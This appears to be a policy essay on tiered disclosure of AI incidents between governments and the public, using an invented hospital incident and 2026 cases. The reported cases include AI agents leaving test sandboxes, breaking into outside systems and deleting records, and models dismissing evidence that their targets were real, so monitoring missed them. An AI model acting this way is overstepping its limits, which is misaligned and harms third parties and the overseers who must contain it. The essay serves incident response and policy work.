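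Glasswing is a useful warning about what selected defenders can achieve, although it gives them a capability rather than facts about one incident, as an annex would. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 reported flaws in Anthropic's records by November, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, and the records may miss some fixes. Still, the gap between findings and fixes is large enough to suggest that finding flaws was not the main obstacle.

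State A should bring the supplier's engineers into the annex from the beginning and keep the number of other experts small. Twenty experts might ask so many questions that the engineers would have less time to finish the fix.

A permanent centre for sharing information about AI incidents could keep the list of approved experts. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society to help rank areas for work on AI security. Dedicated, trusted systems for sharing threat intelligence and incident reports ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The priorities also include vetting personnel for access to sensitive AI capabilities and sharing classified threat intelligence with AI laboratories.

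Such a centre could give members different levels of access, much as Microsoft does. Every member might receive alerts and protective steps, companies that run affected systems might receive signs of recurrence, and a small group of vetted engineers might read the full annex. This would save time because the centre could vet people before an incident and record which products each one understands.

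Opening the centre to a rival would be harder. The leaders' top priority was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets, and it would be awkward to admit Chinese experts to an American centre built partly for that purpose. A national centre could instead prepare the American side of the annex and keep a separate list of people it might allow to meet foreign experts.

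### The annex for the hospital incident

State B nominates four experts and State C nominates two. State A accepts two from State B and one from State C and adds two engineers from other developers that use the same test software. If State B has no law requiring its experts to disclose flaws and State A does not regard it as a rival, all five can read the whole annex at hour 72. Otherwise, State B's two experts receive the annex in stages.

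| Part | Contents | When State B's experts read it, if access is staged |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The exact setting, and how the engineer who installed the software came to miss it | Day 16 |
| Affected components | Name and version of the test software | Day 12 |
| Edited log | Times and types of the agent's actions, with a summary in place of the steps by which it entered hospital systems | Hour 72, without the passage on how it left the test environment |
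| Signs of recurrence | What a developer and a hospital would each see if it happened again | Hour 72 |
| Checks on the fix | The supplier's tests, their results, and cases it has not tried | Day 12 for the results, day 16 for the details |
| Open questions | What State A has not established, and what it is withholding | Hour 72 |

State A leaves out the model's weights, any code that reproduces the escape, and the facts it assigned to no tier at hour 30. State B's experts may well ask about one of those facts, the reason the developer's monitoring missed the agent, because it would help them judge whether the developer would notice another escape. State A can reply that the developer has changed its monitoring and offer to demonstrate that a test escape now raises an alarm.

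Suppose that on day 8 an engineer at another developer finds that the fix closes the route on new installations but leaves it open on older ones that have been upgraded. The supplier corrects the fix in time for day 12. State B's experts may tell their government on day 8 that the fix is not ready and that developers should keep their test environments disconnected. They can give that advice without knowing which setting the supplier missed.

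## What the public is told, and when

When State B's experts report on day 8 that the fix is not ready, their government can act on that report. A patient whose operation disappeared from the schedule a week earlier needed simpler information much sooner. State A also has to assume that attackers, journalists and rival intelligence services will read whatever it tells the public.

A public summary helps people protect themselves, limits rumour, and lets the public hold developers and governments to account. To protect themselves, people mainly need instructions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its first notice about the intrusion of July 2026, advised users to replace their access tokens and check recent activity on their accounts. It also reported no evidence of tampering with the public models on the site, which probably answered the question most users had.

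Accountability depends more on the timeline, including when the developer found out and whom it told. These details may be embarrassing, but attackers can't use them, so an originator rarely has a security reason to omit them.

### The confidentiality rule in the health regulations

Governments already have rules on when a confidential warning about infectious disease may become public. States report serious outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), and Article 11 of WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) governs what WHO may do with the reports. The current text, amended in 2024, has applied since 19 September 2025, except in countries that rejected the amendments.

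WHO first uses a state's report to verify the event, assess it and offer help. Unless the state agrees to wider sharing, WHO does not make the report generally available to other countries until one of four conditions is met. Each condition has a rough counterpart for AI incidents.

| Condition for telling other states | AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| The event is a public health emergency of international concern | The incident reaches an agreed level of severity |
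| WHO has confirmed international spread | The same trouble has appeared in a second country |
| Control measures are unlikely to work, or the state cannot carry them out | The developer cannot stop the agent, or copies of a model's weights are spreading |
| Travel or trade calls for immediate international measures | Many countries use a faulty product and need to disconnect it |

The amendments created a category called "pandemic emergency", which is a kind of international emergency and so meets the first condition. The hospital incident would have met the second within hours.

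WHO then informs the other states in confidence through the Event Information Site, a secure website. PAHO (2023), WHO's regional office for the Americas, describes the site as a means of communicating with each country's designated contact office. WHO must consult the state where the event is happening before releasing the information.

WHO may also publish what it has given to states, but only if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative, independent account. It publishes these notices in *Disease Outbreak News (DONs)* and cautions that they do not cover every event it is responding to. Readers therefore cannot tell from the notices how many other events appear on the restricted site.

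This arrangement gives governments a reason to report early, because a report will not normally be in the newspapers the next day. A state also cannot keep an outbreak secret simply by staying silent, since any country that finds an imported case must tell WHO within 24 hours.

However, the publication test would work badly for the hospitals because it allows publication only after the information has emerged elsewhere, and by then some patients might have missed treatment. An AI agreement should also allow publication when people need to know about an incident to protect themselves. Without a neutral body like WHO to apply either test, the United States and China would have to trust each other's judgement or agree on a short list of facts that either country may publish.

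Article 11 restricts WHO but leaves the affected state free to publish its own information. State B should have the same freedom. Its hospitals saw the appointments disappear, so it can warn patients at any time without using anything State A sent in confidence.

### Severity without cause

Nuclear regulators also tell the public how severe an event is by rating it on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the IAEA and the NEA introduced in 1990. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Events with no safety significance are rated 0.

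Chernobyl and Fukushima are both rated level 7, although a badly run test on a flawed reactor led to Chernobyl and a tsunami led to Fukushima. The public can learn from the rating how serious each accident was, but not why it happened.

Officials rate an event on its effects on people and the environment, the state of the barriers inside the plant, and how many safety measures failed. The highest rating becomes the event's level. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States is rated level 5 mainly because the reactor core was badly damaged, even though little radiation escaped. Rating more than harm would be valuable for AI too, because a stolen model may not have hurt anyone yet, and the theft would be rated 0 on a scale that measured only harm.

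An AI scale could similarly rate an incident on its harm to people and services, whether an agent or a set of weights is outside its developer's control, and which safeguards remain. Publishing only the highest of these ratings would also keep some hazardous detail from the public. If State A published a separate score for safeguards, attackers would learn from a poor one that the developer's monitoring was weak.

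The criteria would have to be much more exact than those now in use. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, which uses AI-generated summaries, has at least two entries for a case in August in which a Meta model entered another company's systems. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (OECD, 2026) says that no damage occurred. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (OECD, 2026) counts the same case as harm to property and a disruption of operations, because the model altered the other company's systems. Both readings are defensible because "damage" has not been defined.

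Ratings also need to be provisional. Japan first rated Fukushima at level 4, then at 5, and didn't raise it to 7 until a month after the tsunami. The revisions made the early ratings look like an attempt to play down the accident, although officials had little information at first. A published rating should include its date, the range the evidence allows and the date of the next review. On INES, the country where the event happened assigns the level, and it has an incentive to choose a low one. State B should at least be able to publish its own rating of the harm in its hospitals.

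### What California will publish

From 1 January 2027, California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to publish a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, with the information anonymised and combined. The office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or US national security. The developers' original reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

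A yearly report comes too late to protect anyone during an incident. It can help with accountability, but less than its title suggests. SB 53 leaves out a loss of control that injures nobody, so the first report may well omit all the testing accidents of 2026, none of which is known to have hurt anyone.

The exception for cybersecurity matches the test for hazardous detail fairly closely. The exception for trade secrets is harder to justify in an urgent warning, because a developer could call almost any fact about an unreleased model a secret. The hospital summary avoids this problem because patients need none of those facts.

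A separate rule in SB 53 is worth copying. When developers redact the safety documents they must publish, they have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. If a government did the same with its public summaries, a later inquiry could check whether it had withheld a fact for security or to avoid embarrassment.

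### How the 2026 incidents became public

Without a general duty to publish, developers largely chose for themselves when to disclose the incidents of 2026.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | First told, where known | Public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 9–13 July | By 21 July | Police, by Hugging Face | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
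| Anthropic, three cases | From April | 24 July | Its testing partner and the three organisations, 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | The affected organisation | 9 September |
| Meta | Not public | Not public | Not public | 5 August, after a press report |
| Google, three companies | May | July | Not public | 18 September, after a newspaper's inquiry |
| OpenAI in Australia | 18 June | By 12 August | The affected agency, 10 September | By 24 September |

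Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the breach first. Its notice described the kinds of data and credentials the intruder had reached, the repairs, and the advice to users. Hugging Face was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer data, and did not know whose model was responsible. Until OpenAI identified its own models five days later, a reader could reasonably have blamed criminals or a hostile state. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to the police.

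OpenAI called its first account preliminary. On 28 July it added that its models had also used four accounts on four other services, and that it was notifying the owners of such services directly. Hugging Face published a long technical report the same day, and later corrected its description of how long the intrusion lasted. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those inside Hugging Face's systems.

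OpenAI's publication prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own test records on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified three cases by the next. Its account of 30 July covered which models were involved, what they had been asked to do, what they did and what Anthropic would change. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions themselves.

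On 9 September, Anthropic reported a fourth case that its first search had missed, and said it had since widened the search to 481 million records. It also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had described the cases as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It now thought the models had dismissed good evidence that the targets were real.

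Britain's AI Security Institute reported an incident of its own more quickly. During its tests of 25–28 July, AI agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the Institute's report to 4 August, a week after the tests ended. Willison, a software developer who keeps a running record of such cases, quotes the main figures in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026): 19 instances in 122 attempts, and no known harm.

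Meta's case became public through the press. The technology site The Information reported it first, citing unnamed sources, according to Shepparton News. Meta confirmed on 5 August that a testing company's mistake had given its model internet access and that the model had exploited a flaw in another firm's service. Meta did not name that firm. Huo (2026) called the statement "very brief and vague" on American public radio, in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would issue "a full retrospective" later.

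Meta's incident reached Congress within days. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called in a letter about it for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations to prevent a more serious incident.

According to Willison, Google had known since July that Gemini had entered three companies' systems, but confirmed it only after The Wall Street Journal asked. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) dates the intrusions to May. Google said it had not published the incident because the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company. The public account described in general terms how the model had got in, but did not name the companies.

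### A late warning in Australia

Of the real cases, the Australian one most resembles the invented hospital incident, because a foreign developer's agent damaged trust in a health service and the government learned of it late. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents the government released in November.

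OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

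The email was a reasonable symptom report. It described what the model had done on the server, stated that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patients' records, and offered a briefing with evidence. But it went to the wrong place, 84 days after the event, and nobody there had reason to treat it as urgent.

*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported on 24 September that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had announced the breach in a speech to the United Nations. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Before the announcement, government staff had worried that OpenAI would publish first. The company apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026). An OpenAI executive appearing before Australian lawmakers on 6 October conceded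 that the company had handled the incident badly (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*).

### Early or complete

The strongest evidence for publishing early is that each disclosure led someone else to look for related incidents. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find three intrusions that at least two of the victims had missed. OpenAI found the Australian breach in its own review after the Hugging Face incident. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also searched its sites for OpenAI's agents and in October reported unauthorised edits and some failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool. None of these searches required enough detail to reproduce the original attack.

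Incidents are also hard to keep quiet, and if an originator waits, a journalist may report the incident first. Willison records that outside researchers exposed an attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a site that distributes software, about four months after it happened. In October, Anthropic described what some of its agents had done without naming the websites involved. The New York Times then reported, citing two sources, that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's site.

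The main argument for delay is that it improves accuracy, and Anthropic's revision supports this. Anthropic says its wish to disclose quickly contributed to its overconfident explanation and led it to rely on the faster search that missed the fourth case. Publishing a month later might have avoided both errors.

A later update could fix the missing case, but the claim about what the models believed was a guess about the cause that a first summary did not need. Anthropic could have published on the same day what its models had done, without giving a reason. The list of actions was also incomplete, since the September account adds that one model deleted records belonging to a company it attacked. An early summary should therefore also say that the damage may turn out to be worse than first reported.

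OpenAI was slow to share its findings with Australian agencies. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the company said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, but admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The email it eventually sent had five paragraphs, most of which it could probably have written in August.

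Two better reasons to wait are that victims should hear before the public does, and that describing an unrepaired flaw can help attackers. The first justifies a delay of days. Anthropic published its cases six days after finding them, and in between told the organisations it could reach. The second justifies withholding the description of the flaw until it is repaired, but not delaying the rest of the account.

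Google's argument for silence is more reasonable than its critics allowed. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accused it in a headline of keeping the case "quiet for months", but by August other developers had already publicised the same testing company's mistake, so another notice would have warned few people. If developers announced every harmless near miss, readers might also start to ignore the announcements. But Google judged the harm itself, and the public could not check that judgement without knowing the case existed. A line in a public register, with a low rating on a fixed scale, would have been enough notice.

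For most incidents, then, the originator should publish early and accept that the account is incomplete.

### The public summary of the hospital incident

State A publishes this summary at hour 24, which is 06:00 UTC on day 2. It has 117 words.

> Between 06:00 and 15:00 UTC yesterday, an AI agent being tested by a company in State A changed or cancelled appointments at 52 hospitals in States B and C. The company has stopped the agent. We have so far found no sign that anyone directed it at hospitals. We do not yet know whether it harmed any patient. Engineers are investigating how it left its test environment, and we will publish the cause once that is safe. If you have an urgent hospital appointment in State B or C in the next two days, telephone the hospital to confirm it. For other appointments, wait for the hospital to contact you. We will publish an update within 48 hours.

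Before publishing, an official should compare every sentence with what the other tiers contain now and what they will contain before the next public update. The second comparison matters for the sentence about the cause. "We do not yet know how it left its test environment" would be true at hour 24, but the engineers find the cause at hour 30, and the next public statement is not due until hour 72. For almost two days, the public page would contradict what State A was telling other governments. The wording above stays true throughout because the engineers are still studying the fault and its repair.

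The first message to State B listed 40 hospitals and the one to State C listed 12, so the public total of 52 is consistent with both. The 7,200 changed appointments were all in State B. If the summary put that figure next to "52 hospitals", State C's government would see a total that left out its own patients. State A therefore publishes no count of appointments until it has one for both countries.

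The wording "So far there is no sign" matches the first message, in which State A marked the same judgement as an estimate. But State A had labelled that part of the message TLP:AMBER+STRICT, so State B's press office could not confirm a sentence that anyone could read on State A's website. State A should re-mark the sentence TLP:CLEAR before publishing it, and send both governments the full text an hour ahead so that hospitals can put more people on the telephones. The developer should also receive the text and agree not to announce anything earlier.

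At hour 30, other governments will pass on the instruction for AI developers to disconnect their test environments. The summary omits this instruction but does not contradict it, and reporters will probably hear of it from the developers. State A's press office can confirm that the instruction is a precaution while engineers prepare a repair, and decline to name the software.

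## How tiers fail, and how to test them beforehand

State A can catch contradictions between tiers by comparing them line by line before it publishes. Other failures are harder to see in advance. A reader may leak a restricted fact, or someone may work it out from facts State A has released. A marking may keep a warning from the people who need it, and a rival may interpret a gap in the account as a lie. Officials can safely provoke most of these failures in an exercise.

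### Leaks

Suppose n people receive a restricted fact, and each has the same probability p of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance that they all keep it secret is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 2 per cent, the results are:

| Recipients | Chance that nobody leaks | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.4% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 66.8% | 33.2% |
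| 60 | 29.8% | 70.2% |

Whether a risk estimate applies to the whole group or to each expert can change who should see the exact setting. On day 3, State A put the risk at 2 per cent for the whole group of vetted experts. If the risk is instead 2 per cent for each expert, the cost under the sharing rule is about $6.8 million for five experts and $20.9 million for twenty. The benefit is $20 million, so State A should share the setting with five experts but not with twenty, unless the extra fifteen would add to the benefit.

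The risk also grows with time. If each reader has a 2 per cent chance of leaking in any month, five readers who must stay silent for six months have a 45 per cent chance of at least one leak.

Readers' chances of leaking a file are often not independent, because readers can share a vulnerability. If all 60 recipients read the file on one server, and it can leak only through a break-in with a 2 per cent chance, the chance of a leak is 2 per cent, whereas 60 independent risks of 2 per cent each would give about 70 per cent. Readers also influence each other. Someone who sees 60 names on a distribution list may take less care, and once a journalist has one source, a second reader may feel free to confirm the story. The risk also varies between readers, since one who has a legal duty to report flaws may be more likely to disclose the information than the other 59 together.

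Experience with software flaws suggests that 2 per cent is pessimistic for people who are used to this work. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, helps companies repair and announce flaws. In *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, Manion (2018) reported knowing of only a few leaks by organisations that the center had privately notified, in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. But nobody can count undetected leaks, and Microsoft's unresolved suspicion of its partners shows how hard it is to trace a leak. Most of the notified organisations also wanted the flaw repaired quietly, which a rival government may not.

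State A might first notice a leak when strangers start scanning the internet for the affected test software, or when a reporter uses a phrase that appears only in the annex. It can trace such a phrase more easily if each expert's copy has slightly different wording. It should also have a public statement ready in case the setting leaks before day 12, because a small group and a short wait only reduce the risk.

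### How the Meltdown and Spectre secret came out

In June 2017, Google researchers told the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws, later named Meltdown and Spectre, that could let one program read another's passwords from a computer's memory. Google gave them 90 days to fix the flaws and left them to decide whether to tell governments, according to Global News. The companies said nothing publicly for roughly six months and agreed to make a joint announcement on 9 January 2018.

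*Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*, a Wall Street Journal article published by Fox Business, reports that Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba were among those who knew of the chip flaws before the news broke. Staff at the US Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from the news on 3 January. The White House's top cybersecurity official wrote that the National Security Agency had not known either. Intel said it had planned to brief the government before the announcement, but the news came out first.

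The government may have had some warning. At a Senate hearing that July, the committee's chairman said that one company, IBM, had reported contacting the government before the disclosure, according to MeriTalk. Whatever IBM passed on apparently did not reach the Homeland Security staff who would have had to advise the public.

A former NSA employee told the Journal it was a "near certainty" that Beijing knew, because the Chinese government monitors such communications. Alibaba said any suggestion that it had shared the information with the government was speculative, and researchers had no evidence that anyone had misused it. Even so, Intel's choice of recipients might have let a rival government find out before its own did. An originator should therefore check whether anyone is missing from the list, as well as who on it might leak.

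The planned date failed without anyone having to leak a document. Programmers repairing Linux, an operating system whose code is public, had to make their changes in the open, so they removed the comments that explained them. The Register's *'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (2018) worked out much of the flaw on 2 January from those changes and other public clues. An AMD engineer had emailed Linux programmers that AMD's chips blocked a certain kind of "speculative" memory access, and an earlier blog post had described an attempt to read protected memory that way. The Register correctly suspected that Intel's chips began some forbidden instructions before checking whether the program had permission.

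Google (2018) published the next day, six days early, citing the press reports and growing speculation. Manion told the Senate that public clues had been appearing since November, and that a long embargo was unlikely to hold in a case that large.

Many defenders were unprepared. Homeland Security's response team first linked to an advisory saying that only a new chip would fully remove the flaws, and later told users to install updates instead. Joyent, a smaller cloud company, complained that others had got "a six-month head start". One hurried repair for Windows 7 let any user take complete control of the computer. Manion attributed such errors partly to lack of time and partly to the difficulty of the problem. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*, two committee chairmen warned that late notice to companies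 that must test repairs can significantly increase the risk.

Manion still judged the process "reasonably successful" because the largest companies protected many users at once, but he thought they had tried too hard to prevent early disclosure. He would first notify the companies that can repair a flaw, then those that build on their products and, in rare cases, emergency response teams and operators of critical infrastructure. The embargo should get shorter as more parties are notified.

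A few days' notice may not help the last group. Microsoft has a programme that warns governments five days before it publishes a flaw, but this secret came out six days early, so the same notice would have come too late. This gives State A another reason to send the disconnect instruction at hour 30, without waiting for the fix.

### Recovering a withheld fact

The Register combined details that each source had considered safe to publish. State B could do the same with the hospital incident. State A's first message omits the developer's name, but it lists the internet addresses from which the agent connected, and public registers show which company holds an address. The public summary adds that the company was testing an AI agent. Unless the addresses belong to a cloud provider, State B's officer could probably identify the developer in minutes. State A cannot prevent this without withholding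 addresses that hospitals need, so it should assume that State B knows the developer's name.

The exact setting is more dangerous to reveal. Suppose AI developers use eight test programs, each with 25 network settings, so any of 200 settings could be at fault. Someone in State B's government could narrow them down as follows.

| Source | What the reader learns | Settings left |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary, hour 24 | The agent left a test environment | 200 |
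| Report to State B's government, hour 72 | The fault is in shared test software, with a fix due on day 12 | 200 |
| Suppliers' public calendars | Only one of the eight programs has a release on day 12 | 25 |
| That program's public code | Engineers have recently edited four network settings | 4 |
| The reader's own copy of the program | One of the four leaves a route to the internet open | 1 |

State A has named neither the program nor the setting, but the date of the fix identifies the program, even though it looks like the most harmless entry in the report. State A could replace the date with "within two weeks", and the supplier could prepare the fix privately and release it with unrelated changes.

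Before each release, someone who has not read the annex should try to work out every withheld fact from the public summary, the report to governments and whatever is on the internet. If that person finds the setting in an afternoon, attackers can too, so State A should release it sooner. Outsiders' questions can also be a warning, for example if someone asks the supplier about two or three particular settings.

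### Warnings that nobody could use

Officials who worry about leaks and inference will be tempted to mark everything more strictly. American audits of cyber threat sharing record what that can cost. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) covers six departments and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in 2023 and 2024. The inspectors found that sharing had improved and that the agencies' policies were sufficient, but they also recorded several complaints:

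- The Commerce and Justice departments could not move threat data from classified sources onto the unclassified systems that needed protection.
- Warnings that reached the Treasury from other agencies were typically classified, and once declassified they often arrived without any context.
- A Treasury security centre received information from CISA several weeks or months after the attackers had been active.
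- Part of the Defense Department occasionally could not get information because it lacked an extra distribution label.

In 2024 CISA stopped sharing classified threat data through its own services, after concluding that any assumed successes did not justify the cost of the technology and staff needed to use the data.

*Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), an earlier study by GAO, Congress's audit office, found similar problems among 14 federal agencies and seven outside bodies. Thirteen of the 21 organisations cited limited sharing of classified or sensitive information as an obstacle, ten cited late sharing, and nine said they lacked information they could act on. In one case of late sharing, the FBI circulated a warning in March 2022 about attacks on election officials that had taken place in October 2021.

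Transport security officials also told GAO that they had difficulty learning the names of companies described as targets in classified reports. Without the names, they could not warn the companies. State A's permission to tell each hospital that it is on the list avoids this problem.

GAO counted how many organisations complained, and neither audit compared the harm from late warnings with the harm leaks would have caused. The evidence therefore shows that over-restriction is common, but not that it does more harm than openness.

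Sending more data does not solve the problem either. The Department of Homeland Security received about 1.05 million threat indicators and defensive measures through its automated system in 2023 and 10.3 million in 2024. The Commerce Department found that many of those it received lacked the context needed to judge whether they were still relevant, and energy companies reported fatigue.

A better remedy is to write the version for the hospital engineer first, at the lowest marking that is safe, and add restricted attachments afterwards. Officials who start from the full account and cut it down have to get every deletion approved before they can send anything. Repeated requests for permission to pass information on and silence from the hospitals are both signs that the marking is too strict.

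### Versions that disagree, and causes that are missing

At hour 24, State A tells State B's government that the agent changed 7,200 appointments there. Suppose the edited log that experts read at hour 72 lists 7,900 changes. Both numbers are right, because the agent changed some appointments twice, but State B's experts could reasonably suspect that State A had understated the damage.

State A can avoid this by keeping one master list of facts, each with a definition, a time and a status, and drafting every tier from it. A wider tier may omit a fact or give it less precisely, as in "more than 7,000 appointments". It must never include a statement that the narrower tier would show to be false. When a fact changes, State A should send a correction that day to everyone who received the old version.

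Withholding the cause of an incident can arouse suspicion even when every statement is consistent. Between hour 72 and day 16, State B's government knows that shared test software was at fault but cannot see the setting. An official there might conclude that the fault does not exist and that State A released the agent on purpose. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), which contains Chatham House's proposals, describes how a lack of evidence about the origins of COVID-19 led to contested accounts, which fed political division and conspiracy theories.

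Marking the entry "withheld", with a reason and a date, helps only if State B believes that State A will not invent an explanation in the meantime. To offer some proof, State A can write down the cause at hour 72, add a long random number to the text, and send State B a cryptographic hash of it (a short code that changes if anyone alters the text). On day 16 State A releases the text, including the number, and State B computes the hash again. If the two hashes match, State A has not changed its explanation. Without the random number, State B could compute the hash for each of the 200 possible settings and see which one matched.

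The hash cannot prove that the explanation was true. The best way to address that doubt is still to have an independent specialist read the annex. State A should watch for State B asking the same question through several offices, which suggests that State B's officials did not believe the first answer.

### What AI crisis exercises have found

Governments have begun to rehearse AI crises, although mostly to test their own decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario run four times at RAND, an American research organisation. In each two-hour session, participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. They first faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it.

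Players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. This is a reason for the first message to keep its field on whether the incident was deliberate. The scenario did not test whether an honest but incomplete notice from another government would have calmed the players.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. The officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download.

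The officials found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence. This supports a detailed symptom report, though it reflects the players' opinions and not a measured effect. The players also lost time debating whether they faced a crisis, a delay that the triggers from Gomez and colleagues are meant to prevent. Another major topic was whether to share threat intelligence only with trusted partners or also with potential adversaries.

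A recipient can also react more drastically than the sender expects. In a simulation at Georgia Tech, a preliminary World Health Organization report described AI-enabled pathogens spreading in Central Asia. The player representing China quickly closed the borders and reimposed lockdowns, causing confusion around the world. The simulation's director had not foreseen this reaction. It is a good reason for senders to state in an early message which steps they consider unnecessary, although one player's choice is poor evidence of what Beijing would do.

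Other exercises deal more directly with notification. SecurityWeek reports that CISA's first AI incident exercise, in 2024, examined what government agencies, companies and international participants needed to share with one another. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a scenario that begins with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory and then adds signs of foreign interference. That order is worth copying because players have to revise an early judgement.

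In both RAND scenarios, all participants represented a single government, so the exercises could not show what happens when two governments hold different versions of the same incident.

### An exercise with separate tiers

Organisers can test the tiers by putting five teams in separate rooms for half a day, using the hospital incident as the scenario. Each team would get only the information its real counterpart would see.

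| Team | What it receives | Task |
|---|---|---|
| State A's contact office | What the developer knows at each hour | Write and mark the messages |
| State B's government | The report to governments and the public summary | Choose a response and warn the hospitals |
| Hospital engineers | Whatever State B's team passes on, and the public summary | Protect the systems and restore bookings |
| Vetted experts | The annex | Check the cause and advise their governments |
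| Collectors | The report to governments, the public summary and prepared "public" sources | Recover the withheld facts |

The organisers stop the clock at hours 12, 24, 30 and 72. At each stop, every player privately writes down what they think caused the incident, whether it was deliberate and what to do next. The answers are private because in an open discussion everyone can quickly adopt a senior official's guess. The organisers might also add a leak on day 5 to see whether State A's team can change its plan. At the end, all the teams compare their documents.

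The limits below are only suggestions.

| Measure | How to count it | Failure it detects | Suggested limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first protective step | Minutes from State A's first message until the engineers take a useful step | Over-restriction | 60 minutes |
| Blocked warnings | Times a player could not pass on a fact that someone needed for protection | Over-restriction | None |
| Wrong attributions | Share of State B's players who name the wrong culprit or wrongly call the incident deliberate | Omission | 10 per cent after the first message |
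| Facts recovered by inference | Withheld facts that the collectors identify before their release dates, and the sources they used | Inference | No hazardous detail |
| Contradictions | Pairs of statements that the teams cannot reconcile | Contradiction | None |
| Unauthorised readers | People who saw an item that its marking should have kept from them | Leaks | None |

The measure for leaks is the weakest, because an exercise can reveal careless forwarding but gives players no reason to sell a fictional secret. Meeting one limit can also make another harder to meet. State A's team, for example, could keep every fact from the collectors by sending almost nothing. The organisers should therefore judge the results for all the limits together.

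A second State B team would make the exercise more informative. Suppose one team receives the usual report and its engineers act after 50 minutes, while the other also receives the cause and its engineers act after 45. The five minutes saved would give State A a better estimate of the benefit in the sharing rule than a guess. With only one team of each kind, though, the gap could easily come from differences between the players.

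Repeating the exercise helps, but a few failed attempts to recover the setting are only weak evidence that it is safe. If collectors have a 30 per cent chance of recovering the setting in any one run, the chance that they fail in four independent runs is 0.7^4, or 24 per cent. The organisers learn more from a single success, because the collectors can explain which sources they combined.

The United States and China could each run the exercise at home first, with their own specialists playing the other side. A joint session could follow, using an invented incident so neither side has to reveal a real weakness. Players might still hide their likely responses from a rival, so the home version would probably give more honest answers about attribution. The joint session would be better at exposing words that the two governments understand differently. After each session, the organisers should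 revise the templates and recruit new players, since previous players already know which setting let the agent out.
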